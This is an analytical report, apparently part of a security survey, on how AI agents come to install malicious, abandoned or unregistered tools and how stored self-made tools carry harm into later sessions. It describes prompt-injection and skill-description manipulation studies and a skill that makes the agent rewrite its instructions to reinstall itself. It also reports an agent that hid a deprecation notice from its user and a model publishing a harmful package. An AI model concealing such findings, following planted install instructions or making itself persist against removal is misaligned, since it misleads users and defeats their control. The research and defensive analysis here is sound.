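Install counts and star ratings measure how much attention an item has received, which is weak evidence that the item is genuine when attention is cheap to buy. People rely on them because a fake with thousands of users seems unlikely. Five of the TrojanPony repositories reached GitHub's trending lists with a combined 2,482 stars, which AIR thinks the attacker very probably bought. One went from 175 to 567 stars in a week.

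The thresholds in Vercel's find-skills, 1,000 installs and 100 stars, would not have stopped these copies. The Paperclip copy had passed the install threshold by the day its installs first appeared, and the repository with 567 stars was well above the star threshold. High thresholds do not solve the problem either. Zenity (2026) reports a separate malicious skill that collected more than 250,000 installs and entered the top 150 of a popular catalog before anyone noticed it. A place on a trending list also makes a skill more popular by bringing in people who would not have found it otherwise.

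Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign of about 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. One repository copied the name and layout of a project with over 67,000 stars. It had only 63 stars, but that was enough to make it look established at a glance. The security company Island, which uncovered the campaign, found more than 600 listings for these repositories on public AI catalogs. Some catalogs reproduced the attacker's page, including the download link, so readers saw it under the catalog's own name.

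These tactics predate skills. Check Point Research has described networks of fake accounts that star and copy one another's repositories to make them look trustworthy. *Fake OSINT and GPT Utility GitHub Repos Spread PyStoreRAT Malware Payloads* (The Hacker News, 2025) describes a closer parallel, in which attackers inflated the stars of developer tools, waited until the tools reached GitHub's trending lists, and then added the harmful code as "maintenance" updates. The difference with skills is that an agent may read the same star counts and act on them.

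A better check is to start from the project's own website or documentation and follow its link to the repository. This would have exposed postmark-mcp, because Postmark's documentation did not list an npm package, and it would have led to paperclipai instead of getpaperclipai. The name alone is poor evidence, since many real companies put "get" in front of their name when the plain one is taken.

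A rule to install only original skills would have protected users from TrojanPony, but it would also have excluded every honest improvement. "ponytail-improved" was not presented as the work of ponytail's author, and improving somebody else's open-source project is normal and useful. An operator who wants a modified copy can compare it with the original and ask what each added file is for. This copy included a Windows program, which a skill about writing shorter code does not need, so asking that question would have exposed it faster than any number on its page.

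The attacker used a stolen GitHub access key to add harmful files to 20 repositories that belonged to a real developer, known as Akagi201. Someone who carefully checked the publisher would have found the right person and installed the malware anyway. The useful evidence in those repositories was the unexpected change to the files.

### Why removal is not recall

Removing a skill from a catalog stops new downloads but doesn't notify people who already installed it. The publisher of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm after Koi contacted him, but as both Koi and Snyk point out, installed copies kept running. Those copies would keep sending emails to the same address until someone uninstalled them or blocked the address. Deleting the package may also have made it harder for users to check what they had installed, because they could no longer look it up.

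Vercel and GitHub acted quickly against the Paperclip copies, but Zenity Labs expects the instructions to survive on users' machines, in other repositories and in catalogs that collect skills from elsewhere. The account that published TrojanPony's fake skills is gone, yet 413 forks of its repositories were still online in late November, nearly four months after the last original appeared. Each fork has its own owner and address, so GitHub has to find and remove each one separately, and any catalog that indexes GitHub can pick up a fork as if it were new.

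The install counters record that an installation happened but not who did it, so they cannot help with a recall or give the number of victims. None of the accounts of the Paperclip campaign mentions a notice to the people who had installed the skills. Operators have to hear the news and search their own machines. Zenity Labs published repository names, version numbers and fingerprints to help with that search, but a fingerprint matches only an exact copy, and a skill folder that someone has edited or renamed may match nothing on the list.

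Some skills are hard to remove. Zenity found one that directs the agent to change its own standing instructions so that the agent reinstalls the skill if someone deletes it. If an operator deleted only the skill's folder, her agent would install it again, and she might think the deletion had failed.

As in ClawHavoc, deleting the skill is not enough once the harmful program has run, and Zenity Labs recommends treating both the agent and the computer as compromised. MopsStealer sets up four scheduled tasks that restart it after a reboot, and AIR advises reinstalling the operating system and changing every password from a different, clean device. Changing passwords may not keep the attacker out, because the malware in the FakeGit campaign also copied active logins, which can give access to an account without the password. In that case, the operator also has to end those sessions and cancel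 the access keys, which requires knowing which accounts the agent could reach on the day it ran the program.

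## How agents decide what to install: abandoned servers, unowned names and persuasive descriptions

To install a tool, an agent needs its name, which may come from the model's training data, a company's documentation or a catalog search. The attackers behind ClawHavoc and the Paperclip copies targeted catalogs. Names from training data or documentation can mislead an agent even without an attacker, because they may be out of date.

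### Names from the model's memory

A developer who tells a coding agent to "set up a GitHub MCP" leaves the choice of package to the agent. GitHub maintains its own MCP server, but Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a session in which the agent chose an older server that Anthropic had published as a reference example. The maintainers had already archived its repository and posted a notice that it would get no more security updates.

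Glow Labs, the research team at the security company Glow, found this session while reviewing transcripts of real coding work and named the pattern MCPhantom in November 2026. The study covered sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server, which is one that its maintainers advise people to stop using. The user had asked for the old package by name in 2% of those sessions, and in the other 98% the name appears to have come from the model's training data. Glow Labs found the pattern in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and two other Claude products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

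Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which a deprecated server turned up, so the 98% does not measure how often agents choose deprecated servers. Sessions in which the agent correctly recalled a current server were left out, and a hundred sessions with deprecated servers could have come from two hundred requests or from a hundred thousand. Even within the sample, the figure rests on inference, because a transcript can show that the user did not supply the name but not where the model learned it.

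Timing probably explains much of the problem. The maintainers archived at least one of the reference servers in May 2025, about six months after MCP appeared. Tutorials written in those months would naturally have used the reference servers. A model trained on them would learn the servers' names well, and a later archive notice would not change what it had already learned.

Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the old servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker could use a prompt injection to run any command on the developer's machine through this server, although the developer had agreed only to web browsing. The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope because they no longer look after the server. Nobody has yet seen an attacker use the flaw, but every new installation adds a machine that will stay vulnerable.

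Looking a package up before installing it is a safeguard only if the agent acts on what it finds or tells the user. In one session, the agent looked up a package and npm returned a notice that it was deprecated. The agent installed it anyway and never told the user. One session is not enough to show how often this happens, but it is a clear failure of oversight, because the user was relying on the agent to report what it found and the notice was the fact most likely to change her mind.

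Since July 2025, npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted, or roughly a million a month. Five of the packages are among npm's 100 most popular for MCP. Some of these downloads don't reflect an agent's decision, because developers often start an MCP server with npx, a command that fetches an npm package and runs it in one step. A configuration written in early 2025 can therefore still fetch the old package whenever it runs on a fresh machine. The total is better evidence of how many installations depend on abandoned code than of how often agents choose it.

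### Who could stop the old names

Nadav Cohen, a vulnerability researcher at Glow, told Help Net Security that four parties could do something about this. Harness makers could refuse deprecated servers, or at least warn the operator, and they could check already installed servers as well as new ones. Cohen objects that this works only if every harness does it. That seems too strict, because a warning in one popular harness would protect everyone who uses it.

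The companies that train the models could update what the models know, but Cohen considers this unlikely because changing a model's weights is very expensive. Companies regularly release new models, and the training data for these will include some of the newer names. But the old tutorials will still be on the web when companies collect that data, and by then maintainers will have abandoned other packages.

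The owners of the packages could repair the flaws, which Cohen calls the only fix that protects people who keep using the old servers. The maintainers of the Puppeteer server declined, though they said they would look at marking its npm package as deprecated, which would produce a warning but still let the package install. Owners can't delete the popular packages either. Under npm's rules, an owner can withdraw a package only if it has no other owners, no other public package depends on it, and it had fewer than 300 downloads over the previous week. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week. The registry removes malware, but Cohen found no case in which it had removed a package for being vulnerable.

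Security companies are the fourth party. Many harnesses let outside software inspect a command before it runs, and that software could block the installation of deprecated servers today, without anyone else having to act. Glow is a security company and has an interest in this answer, but the answer is practical because other security tools tend to miss these servers. A monitoring program on the laptop detects a trusted process installing a public package, and a tool that checks a project's list of dependencies finds no entry for a server that npx fetched.

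A model working from memory can also produce a package name that never existed. *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) points out that attackers can register such names on the public registries, and that agents resolve package names without a person there to notice a problem. The security company Aikido, in *agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands*, describes an npx command for a nonexistent package that had spread through copied skills. No major repository contained it, and a researcher registered the name as a harmless placeholder before anyone was hurt. Agents that loaded those skills read the invented name in what looked like documentation, rather than producing it from memory.

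### Names from a company's own website

Some companies publish a file called llms.txt, which describes a website in plain text for AI agents. For a software product, the file often includes installation commands. It can also correct a model's outdated knowledge. According to Evil Martians' *3 rules for getting AI agents to find, use—and not exploit—your devtool*, the payments company Stripe uses its file to steer agents away from interfaces it has retired. This works only while somebody keeps the file up to date, and mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time because ordinary visitors never see the file.

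In August 2026 Ars Technica reported on researchers who had looked for such mistakes. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reproduces the main figures. The researchers scanned 6,214 live domains of defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 files named llms.txt or llms-full.txt. On 120 of the sites, just under 2%, a file pointed to at least one software package or web domain that nobody had registered. Хакер's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) counts 227 such instructions in total.

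Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the researchers' company as Pandex and gives counts of 8,565 files and 237 references. Each number differs from the other version by a single digit, so a copying error is more likely than a second scan. The names were available because some packages no longer existed or had moved, others did not exist yet, and some names were typing errors. Companies had also let web domains expire while their instructions still pointed to them.

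Until somebody registers such a name, an agent that tries to install the package gets an error. The researchers registered a handful of the free names and published harmless packages under those names that sent a signal to the researchers' server when run. The first signal from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which program had started each installation, and which program had started that one. These records showed that Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, had been involved.

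The experiment therefore confirmed that strangers' code ran inside real companies and that agents took part in installing it. It did not show how many of the few dozen signals came from agents, or whether a person had approved any of the installations. Tom's Hardware reports that the first signal came after four minutes. That speed is weak evidence that an agent installed the code, because security companies automatically run newly published packages to inspect them. The records of which program started the installation are much better evidence.

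Pandex also tested agents directly by asking them to use all of a vendor's documentation to build and run a small project with that vendor's software. The request did not mention llms.txt, and nobody had planted hostile text for the agents to read. OpenAI's Luna and Sol models ran the researchers' package at least 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 at a medium effort setting ran it 30% of the time. Tom's Hardware attributes the higher rates to the greater autonomy of frontier models. That explanation is doubtful because Opus 4.8 is also a capable recent model. The differences may be due as much to how each company trains its models to treat instructions they find. Even at a 30% rate, a vendor would expose many of its customers if thousands of agents read its documentation.

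### The command in Clerk's file

Clerk sells login software for other companies' websites. Its file for agents included an npx command that looked like a routine repair tool, but no package on npm had that name. An unknown party registered the name before the researchers got to it and published real malware under it.

Clerk corrected the file after the researchers reported the problem. According to Хакер, the company said the command was safe if the agent had already installed one of Clerk's own packages, which contains a program with that name. This fits how npx works, since it looks for a matching program in the project first and goes to the public registry only if it finds none. The command was therefore dangerous only for customers who had not installed the package, and a Clerk employee who tested it on her own machine could easily have seen it work. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni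 u opasnom propustu* reports that nobody knows whether the malware infected anyone this way.

Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, points out that these cases, unlike prompt injection, need no hostile text. The company writes an honest instruction, which becomes dangerous when somebody else later claims the name in it. Filters for suspicious wording and models trained to resist manipulation can do little, because the instruction is not manipulative. Starting from a project's own website would have exposed postmark-mcp and the Paperclip copies, but it fails here because the bad name is on that website.

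How much this matters depends on how often agents read these files. The nonprofit web archive Common Crawl cites a study of 137,210 domains by the search-analytics company Ahrefs. About 28% published an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests, leaving roughly 1,150 that were fetched. Evil Martians notes that crawlers do not request the file unprompted, but agents reach it when they follow links through documentation or a user pastes in an address. Agents are more likely to reach a software vendor's file this way than a restaurant's, so the Ahrefs figure probably understates the exposure of the companies Pandex studied. Agents also read ordinary documentation pages, which can contain the same outdated commands.

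TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives two remedies, cleaning up the documentation and preventing agents from treating it as executable instructions. The first is easy, because a company can automatically check whether it still controls every package and domain named in its files, and repeat the check whenever the files change. The second is harder to apply fully, since a developer who asks an agent to set up a vendor's software wants it to follow the vendor's installation instructions. Agents could still check who owns a package before running the command that installs it.

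### Names from a catalog search

An agent that relies on memory or documentation often starts with one name, while a catalog search gives it several to choose from. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026), a University of Maryland study, tested how much a skill's text can influence the order of the search results and the agent's choice among them. The researchers took 100 real skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompts), and changed the text of SKILL.md but not the code.

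Their first experiment concerned search. Many catalogs convert the user's query and each skill's text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and rank skills by how close their numbers are to the query's. The researchers appended a short passage to each skill, about 1% of the average file's length. With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of comparisons, and its score rose by 16% on average.

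The effect on rank was also large. When the researchers ranked each altered skill against the 20 skills in its category, it reached the top three 56% of the time, the top five 65% and the top ten 80%. Random placement among 20 would give about 15%, 25% and 50%. The same baseline weakens the finding that the attack transfers between models. In one test, the researchers fitted the added text to a different embedding model, using only the scores that model returned, and then tried it on OpenAI's. Those skills reached the top three in 14% to 18% of cases and the top ten in about 50%, no better than random placement. Saha and colleagues describe the transferred results as weaker but still meaningful, which holds for versions made with full access to the other model. Those reached the top ten in 60% to 62% of cases. An attacker who can't test text against the catalog's own search model therefore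 has a much harder task.

Catalogs also take popularity into account. For a more realistic test, the researchers used a ranking score modeled on ClawHub's:

S(s, q) = S_lex(s, q) + S_vec(s, q) + 0.08 log(1 + downloads)

Here s is the skill and q is the query. The first term measures matching words and the second measures the closeness of the embeddings. A skill with no downloads gets nothing from the third term, because log(1) is 0. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, a skill with 579 downloads, the average that the researchers estimated from 3,000 ClawHub skills, gets 0.08 × 6.36, or about 0.51, and one with 100,000 downloads gets 0.08 × 11.51, or about 0.92.

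The first 579 downloads therefore add more to the score than the next 99,421. This helps honest newcomers by keeping the most popular skills from crowding out everything else. It also lets an attacker who fakes a few hundred downloads gain more than half the bonus of a skill with 100,000.

The formula also lets us compare the effect of added text with that of downloads. Suppose a skill's embedding score is 0.40 and the added text raises it by the average 16%, or about 0.07. An average skill would need to go from 579 downloads to roughly 1,300 to gain as much. A new skill would need only two downloads, which add 0.09.

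The test results fit this pattern. At the average download count, the altered skills beat the unaltered baseline in 74% of cases. The researchers also tracked downloads of the 50 newest skills on ClawHub for an hour. Altered versions with no download history won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later. A small advantage in wording seems to matter most before there are any downloads, and early downloads can quickly outweigh it.

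### A preference without a difference

In the second experiment, which started after the search, Saha and colleagues gave an agent a task and two skills that could do it, an original and a copy that was identical except for one extra sentence in its description. The extra sentence made the skill sound more capable, more urgent to use, better maintained or more trustworthy. They ran 2,000 trials with each of four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B), using Hermes as the harness.

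The agents chose the reworded copy in 77.6% of trials. All four models preferred it, and Gemma and Qwen chose it more than 80% of the time. Directive wording and exaggerated claims about ability had the strongest effects.

When two skills do the same job and an agent picks the one described as well maintained, it treats the seller's unsupported claim as evidence. The choice would be sensible if descriptions were honest, and the user would lose nothing by it. But anyone can add such a claim, and an attacker has more reason to do so than an honest author who has already found users.

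The 77.6% also comes from a test that favors persuasion, because when two options are otherwise identical, any difference in the text can settle the choice. A longer description may also have some advantage whatever it contains. Real search results differ in function, publisher and popularity, so one sentence should usually matter less. The experiment did not include a Claude model, so it does not show how the most common models in Claude Code would behave. We also can't multiply the search result by the selection result to get an overall success rate, because the researchers measured each with different changes to the text and against different competitors.

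### When a confirmation would have helped

Asking a person to confirm each installation may not prevent all of these problems. The person would see the name before the agent used it, but often they would see only the command that the agent wants to run. Aikido observes that most people approve npx prompts by habit. Even a careful developer might have approved the old GitHub server, because its name includes "github" and it was published under the protocol's own name. In some of Glow Labs' sessions the agent only suggested a server, so a person would already have had to decide whether to install it.

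For a deprecated server, the prompt would need to show the deprecation notice and the date of the last release, preferably with a link to the server that the service itself maintains. A developer who learned that GitHub maintains a current alternative would have little reason to choose the abandoned one. The harness should get this information directly from the registry and display it with ordinary code. If it asks the model to summarize the package instead, the model may omit the notice, as the agent did in the session Glow Labs described.

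A deprecation notice would not help with an unowned name that somebody has just claimed, because the new package would look active. It would be more useful to show when the package first appeared and who published it. In Pandex's experiment, a prompt could have shown that the package was less than an hour old and came from an account unrelated to the vendor. Age becomes less useful if an attacker registers the name and waits, but the publisher remains a good check. On npm, only Clerk can publish under the prefix @clerk, so a supposed Clerk tool without that prefix is worth checking. Flagging such tools would produce some false alarms, since companies publish some genuine packages without a prefix.

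A catalog choice is harder to check because the person usually sees the winning skill with the same persuasive description the agent read. In a later study, *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how agents choose among installed skills. Human reviewers blocked text that openly steered the choice, such as an order to pick a particular skill, in 91.4% of judgments, but they blocked subtly worded material in only 2.9%. People therefore have little chance of spotting an ordinary-looking description that someone has tuned to sway the agent.

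In the Maryland experiment, showing the person both skills side by side would have helped, with the one differing sentence marked and each skill's publisher and publication date listed. Software can confirm that two folders contain the same instructions and scripts, which few people would check by hand. The person could then see that the agent had based its choice on an unsupported claim, and pick the publisher she knew. If she knew neither publisher, she could at least see that she had no good reason to prefer the copy.

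A confirmation may also need to show where the instruction to install came from. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports a case from Forever Security. A file disguised as engineering guidelines appeared in a customer's Downloads folder and directed OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious npm package. Forever's software stopped the real attempt, but Codex carried out the instructions more than 90% of the time in the company's own tests, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malware.

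Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there. She had worked there before the file arrived, so the folder was already trusted. The package was part of a campaign that had gone unnoticed on npm for about two years, so its age might not have made her suspicious either. The reason for the installation would have looked strange, because she had asked for something else and the request to install the package came from a file she had never opened.

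People will stop reading such detailed prompts if every routine installation produces one. A harness could skip the prompt for packages the operator has already approved and reserve the full version for a new publisher, a very recent package, a deprecated one, or an installation with no evident connection to the task. An agent working overnight can postpone such an installation until morning and continue with work that does not depend on it.

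## Agents that adopt outside code and build their own tools: the misevolution experiments

In the cases described so far, agents took tools that other people had published or recommended. An agent can also write a tool itself, or turn a project it finds online into one, and keep the result for later tasks. Researchers call such agents self-evolving. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for the term: some measure of success guides the changes, the changes last beyond the current session, and the agent decides when and what to change without asking a person at each step. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allows human approval but requires the agent to reuse what it saved and work better as a result.

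*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) describes earlier systems in which the tools an agent wrote usually disappeared after use, and presents one that keeps them in a library and later merges, sorts and prunes them. A flawed tool that is stored can cause trouble beyond the task it was written for, whenever a later task looks similar enough for the agent to reuse it.

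### Tools that agents wrote and reused

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the word misevolution for self-evolution in an unintended and harmful direction. They tested changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. The tool experiments are the most relevant here, but the models are now old, so their rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models.

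The first tool experiment had 25 cases of two tasks each. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write and store a tool. The second was similar but carried a security risk. In one case, the user asked for a function that checks whether a web address belongs to a given domain. The agent's function checked only the end of the address, so it accepted "malicious_example.com" as part of "example.com". The flaw hardly mattered until the second task, when the agent used the function to check a list of links and decide where to redirect them.

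Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assessed whether the agent had handled the second task safely. It assessed the agent's plan and code alongside examples of vulnerable code, so a case could count as unsafe without a successful attack. It also distinguished between tools that were flawed from the start and sound tools that the agent used without the necessary checks.

On average, the eight models failed in 65.5% of cases. The paper's introduction gives "over 76%", but 76% was the result for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight. The test had only 25 cases, and the best and worst models were five cases apart. In nearly half of the failures the stored tool was sound, so even inspecting it perfectly when the agent saved it would not have caught the problem.

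The instructions encouraged agents to build tools by offering rewards for helpful ones, and also offered a million dollars for a correct solution. The experiment also had no comparison group that wrote fresh code for the second task. A model that writes an insecure function once may write it again, so the results do not show how much of the risk came from storing the tool.

### How eight projects became 371 malicious samples

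In the second experiment, the agent adopted outside code. The researchers started with eight popular GitHub projects, including AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. They took harmful code from an existing research collection and asked a large coding model whether each piece could plausibly be hidden in a particular file. If so, the model added the code to the file and disguised it. The researchers discarded samples that posed no real threat, put each remaining altered file back into its project and turned the whole project into one long text. This produced 371 samples, an average of about 46 per project.

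The model being tested received this text and had to package the project as a tool. Shao and colleagues report how often it refused, but they asked the judge whether the tool's designer had noticed any security problem or built in any protection. A model could therefore get credit for a refusal while still packaging the project. Even by this broader standard, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each got credit for only one sample out of 371, and the best model for 27.

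| Model, 2025 tests | Unsafe second task | Flawed tool | Sound tool used unsafely | Refused malicious project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 28% | 40% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% | 2.70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% | not reported |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% | 2.16% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% | 0.27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% | not reported |
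| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% | 7.28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% | 4.85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.27% |

The instructions probably explain much of this result too. The researchers told the model to read mainly the readme, the page that introduces a project, and to use the code only for reference, but the harmful additions were in the code. When the researchers told models to assess the project's safety and refuse anything unsafe, the refusal rate rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models could recognize much of the harmful code when told to check for it, though they still accepted about three samples in ten.

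### The repetition with newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments with 11 newer models in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, dated 15 February. The lead author, Dongrui Liu, also supervised work on the 2025 paper (Yi Liu, who led two of the catalog studies, is a different person). The two teams share several authors and a laboratory, and the experiments again use 25 and 371 test cases. The report therefore updates the earlier results but doesn't check them independently.

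In the table, "reminder" means an added instruction to treat self-made tools and downloaded code as potentially unsafe. All figures are failure rates.

| Model, 2026 tests | Unsafe reuse | With reminder | Accepted malicious project | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 20% | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 40% | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 16% | 95.0% | 2.7% |
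| Qwen3-max | 44% | 36% | 94.1% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 44% | not reported | 94.1% | not reported |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 32% | 32% | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 44% | 32% | 93.3% | 60.3% |
| Grok 4 | 48% | 32% | 94.4% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 52% | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 52% | 44% | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 52% | 48% | 82.1% | 65.5% |

The average rate of unsafe reuse was about 43%, well below the 65.5% reported in 2025. Some of the drop may be progress, but the newer report counts a failure only if the agent reused its stored tool, while the older paper counted any unsafe handling of the second task. Liu and colleagues also stress that the failure rate was zero before they turned self-evolution on. For the reuse test, that zero follows from the definition, because an agent without stored tools cannot reuse one.

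The report concludes that reminders are "fundamentally inadequate". That is fair for Kimi K2, Doubao and Seed-OSS, which accepted nearly as many malicious projects with a reminder as without one, but too sweeping for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, where one added instruction cut acceptance to about 3%. However, the report gives no results for clean projects, so a model that refused everything would have scored even better.

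For most models, the reminder did less to prevent unsafe reuse. Kimi K2 failed three more times than before, which could be chance in a set of 25. One likely reason is that a model can notice disguised data theft if it looks for it, but a tool the agent wrote for an honest purpose may contain nothing suspicious.

### A tool that was safe the first time

Shao and colleagues show this with an agent running GPT-4.1. A user first asked it to remove personal identifiers from a company's standard customer table, which had columns for name and phone number along with ordinary business data. The agent wrote a tool that compared column names with a fixed list of obvious identifiers, and the tool worked for this table.

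In the second request, the user wanted to share medical records with a commercial team. The table contained each patient's name, phone number, postal code, age, gender, appointment time, hospital department and medication. The agent reused its tool, which removed only the names and phone numbers. If one row described a 71-year-old woman from a small village who visited the cancer department on a Tuesday morning, a neighbor might recognize her and learn what medication she takes.

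The code had not changed between the two tasks. A scanner would have found a short, harmless function, and someone who tested it on the customer table would have approved it. The agent wrongly assumed that "remove the identifiers" meant the same thing for both tables. The second request made this mistake more likely because it included a tight deadline and an instruction to use existing data-processing capabilities, and a hurried employee might have made the same mistake.

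The researchers wrote this case and four others by hand as illustrations, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. In another case, an agent wrote a tool that made two folders identical, then chose it to update a single settings file on a live system. The tool would have deleted every other settings file in that folder.

Shao and colleagues recommend scanning a new tool before the agent stores it and having a second model judge its safety again each time the agent reuses it. They did not test this combination. Only the second check could have helped the patients, and only if the judge saw the new data as well as the tool. Storing the tool with a note of what it was made for, such as "customer tables; removes direct identifiers only", would also help, because the agent could compare the note with the new task.

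### Why a stored tool outlasts the session

A person is most likely to notice a bad tool while the agent is writing it. She knows what she asked for, the code may be on her screen, and the harness may ask her to approve running it. Once the session ends, that context is gone, but the tool remains with its name and description. In Liu and colleagues' setup, the system retrieved the three stored tools whose descriptions most closely matched a later task. A user who sees the agent choose an existing tool may be reassured, since it presumably worked before.

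A self-made tool also lacks the outside checks that a catalog item might have. Lin and colleagues point out that it has no external audit trail. There are also no other users to report it and no catalog to withdraw it from.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team, tested this persistence directly in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. In their example, a user asks an agent to write a Git hook, a small script that runs automatically when a developer works with a project's files. The user wants the hook to send local settings files to a team address and to be saved as the standard. The agent turns this into a skill. Much later, someone in a new session asks only for the project's standard hooks, and the agent writes one that sends a private settings file to that outside address. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

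The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Groups of three malicious tasks alternated with groups of three harmless ones, and the last three tasks were harmless requests in a new session. Between tasks, they wiped everything except the skill library, so any harm that carried over had to come through the saved skills. They tested 21 combinations of four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) and several methods of turning experience into skills.

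Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, retrieved them in the new session in 19, and did harm there in 15. In those 15, harm ranged from one task out of 75, a result OpenClaw also produced with no saved skills, to 30.7% of tasks. The amount of harm depended heavily on the method of saving skills. EvoSkill led to harm in at least a quarter of the final tasks on every harness, while SkillOpt led to none, although it also produced unsafe skills.

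These results weaken a claim by Lin and colleagues, who describe a ratchet in which a dangerous tool stays for good once it has proved useful. A saved tool does harm only if a later task retrieves it and the agent follows it, and either step can fail. Their case study of Hermes measured whether attacks persisted, not whether they later caused harm. All 40 attacks left something lasting in the agent, and the built-in security scanner blocked only one attempt. This is strong evidence that the scanner did not protect the route by which Hermes changes itself, but an attack can persist without having hurt anyone.

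Mao and colleagues propose a defense called SafeEvolve, which removes unsafe passages when the agent saves a skill and ranks risky skills lower at retrieval. On OpenClaw, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. They report in their summary that usefulness stayed within 0.4 points, but that figure is from the learning phase. In the new session, the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A revised version reduced completion by only 1.3 points, with harm at 5.3%. SecureClaw, an existing rule-based tool, did about as well on harm (4.7%) and raised completion to 60.0%. SafeEvolve was much better at preventing the agent from retrieving unsafe skills, which may matter more over a period longer than three tasks.

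An operator who wants to remove what an agent has learned may have to look in several places. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents use Moltbook, a discussion site for bots, for 48 hours and found that the agents stored what they read in six forms, including notes, logs, code, skill files and the SOUL file, which holds OpenClaw's basic instructions. The lasting changes were not always harmful. Four models fell for fewer of 30 prompt-injection attacks after adopting a SOUL file that one agent had rewritten during the experiment. Many popular Moltbook posts at the time were about security, so the agents may have picked up good advice.

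### How far the experiments stand for ordinary use

The malicious samples resemble a real method of attack, since the Paperclip and TrojanPony attackers also altered copies of useful projects. The test differed from real use in ways that could have raised or lowered the acceptance rates. A working agent could look up the publisher or search the files for suspicious code, which a model reading one long text could not do. But the test showed the model the harmful code, whereas a working agent may run a project without opening most of its files. Every sample was malicious, so an acceptance rate of 90% indicates what might happen when an agent encounters such a project, but not how often it will encounter one.

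Similarly, the researchers chose the second task in each reuse case because it could expose a known kind of weakness, so the 24% to 56% range should not be applied to an agent's everyday work.

Mao and colleagues offer a better hint about everyday work. When they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This does not rule out misevolution without an attacker, because Mao and colleagues looked for a completed harmful goal, such as sending private files away, while Shao and colleagues also counted insecure code that nobody had exploited. An agent could go for months without completing a harmful goal while filling its library with insecure tools.

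The task sequences were also unrealistically hostile, because an attacker wrote half of the tasks the agent learned from. An attacker might need fewer, since in a test of two combinations the harm rate reached 35.3% after three malicious tasks and rose only to 41.3% after nine. Those two combinations were probably worse than average, because their rate was 16.0% even with no malicious tasks. All 21 combinations also ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, so a result for "Claude Code" or "Codex" is evidence about the harness, not about the Claude or GPT models people normally use with it.

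Glow Labs found agents installing abandoned servers in sessions of ordinary work, but none of these tool experiments draws on records of such work. An operator could start such a record by logging each tool an agent saves, the task it was for and every later use. Saved tools are usually plain files, so old versions are easy to keep. Zhou and colleagues note that resources of this kind are often easier to edit than changes to an agent's control logic or model.

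### Agents as publishers

A tool that an agent makes for itself can also reach people who have never used that agent. If an agent saves a skill inside a public project on GitHub, SkillsMP may pick it up and offer it to strangers, even if nobody decided to publish it. The project's owner may not know that the skill exists.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a plainly harmful package from its model Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems during a misconfigured evaluation. Anadolu Agency reported that the package was on PyPI, where the Paperclip attacker had also published malware. There may have been fewer than 15 victims, since some systems could have shared an owner or been security companies' test machines.

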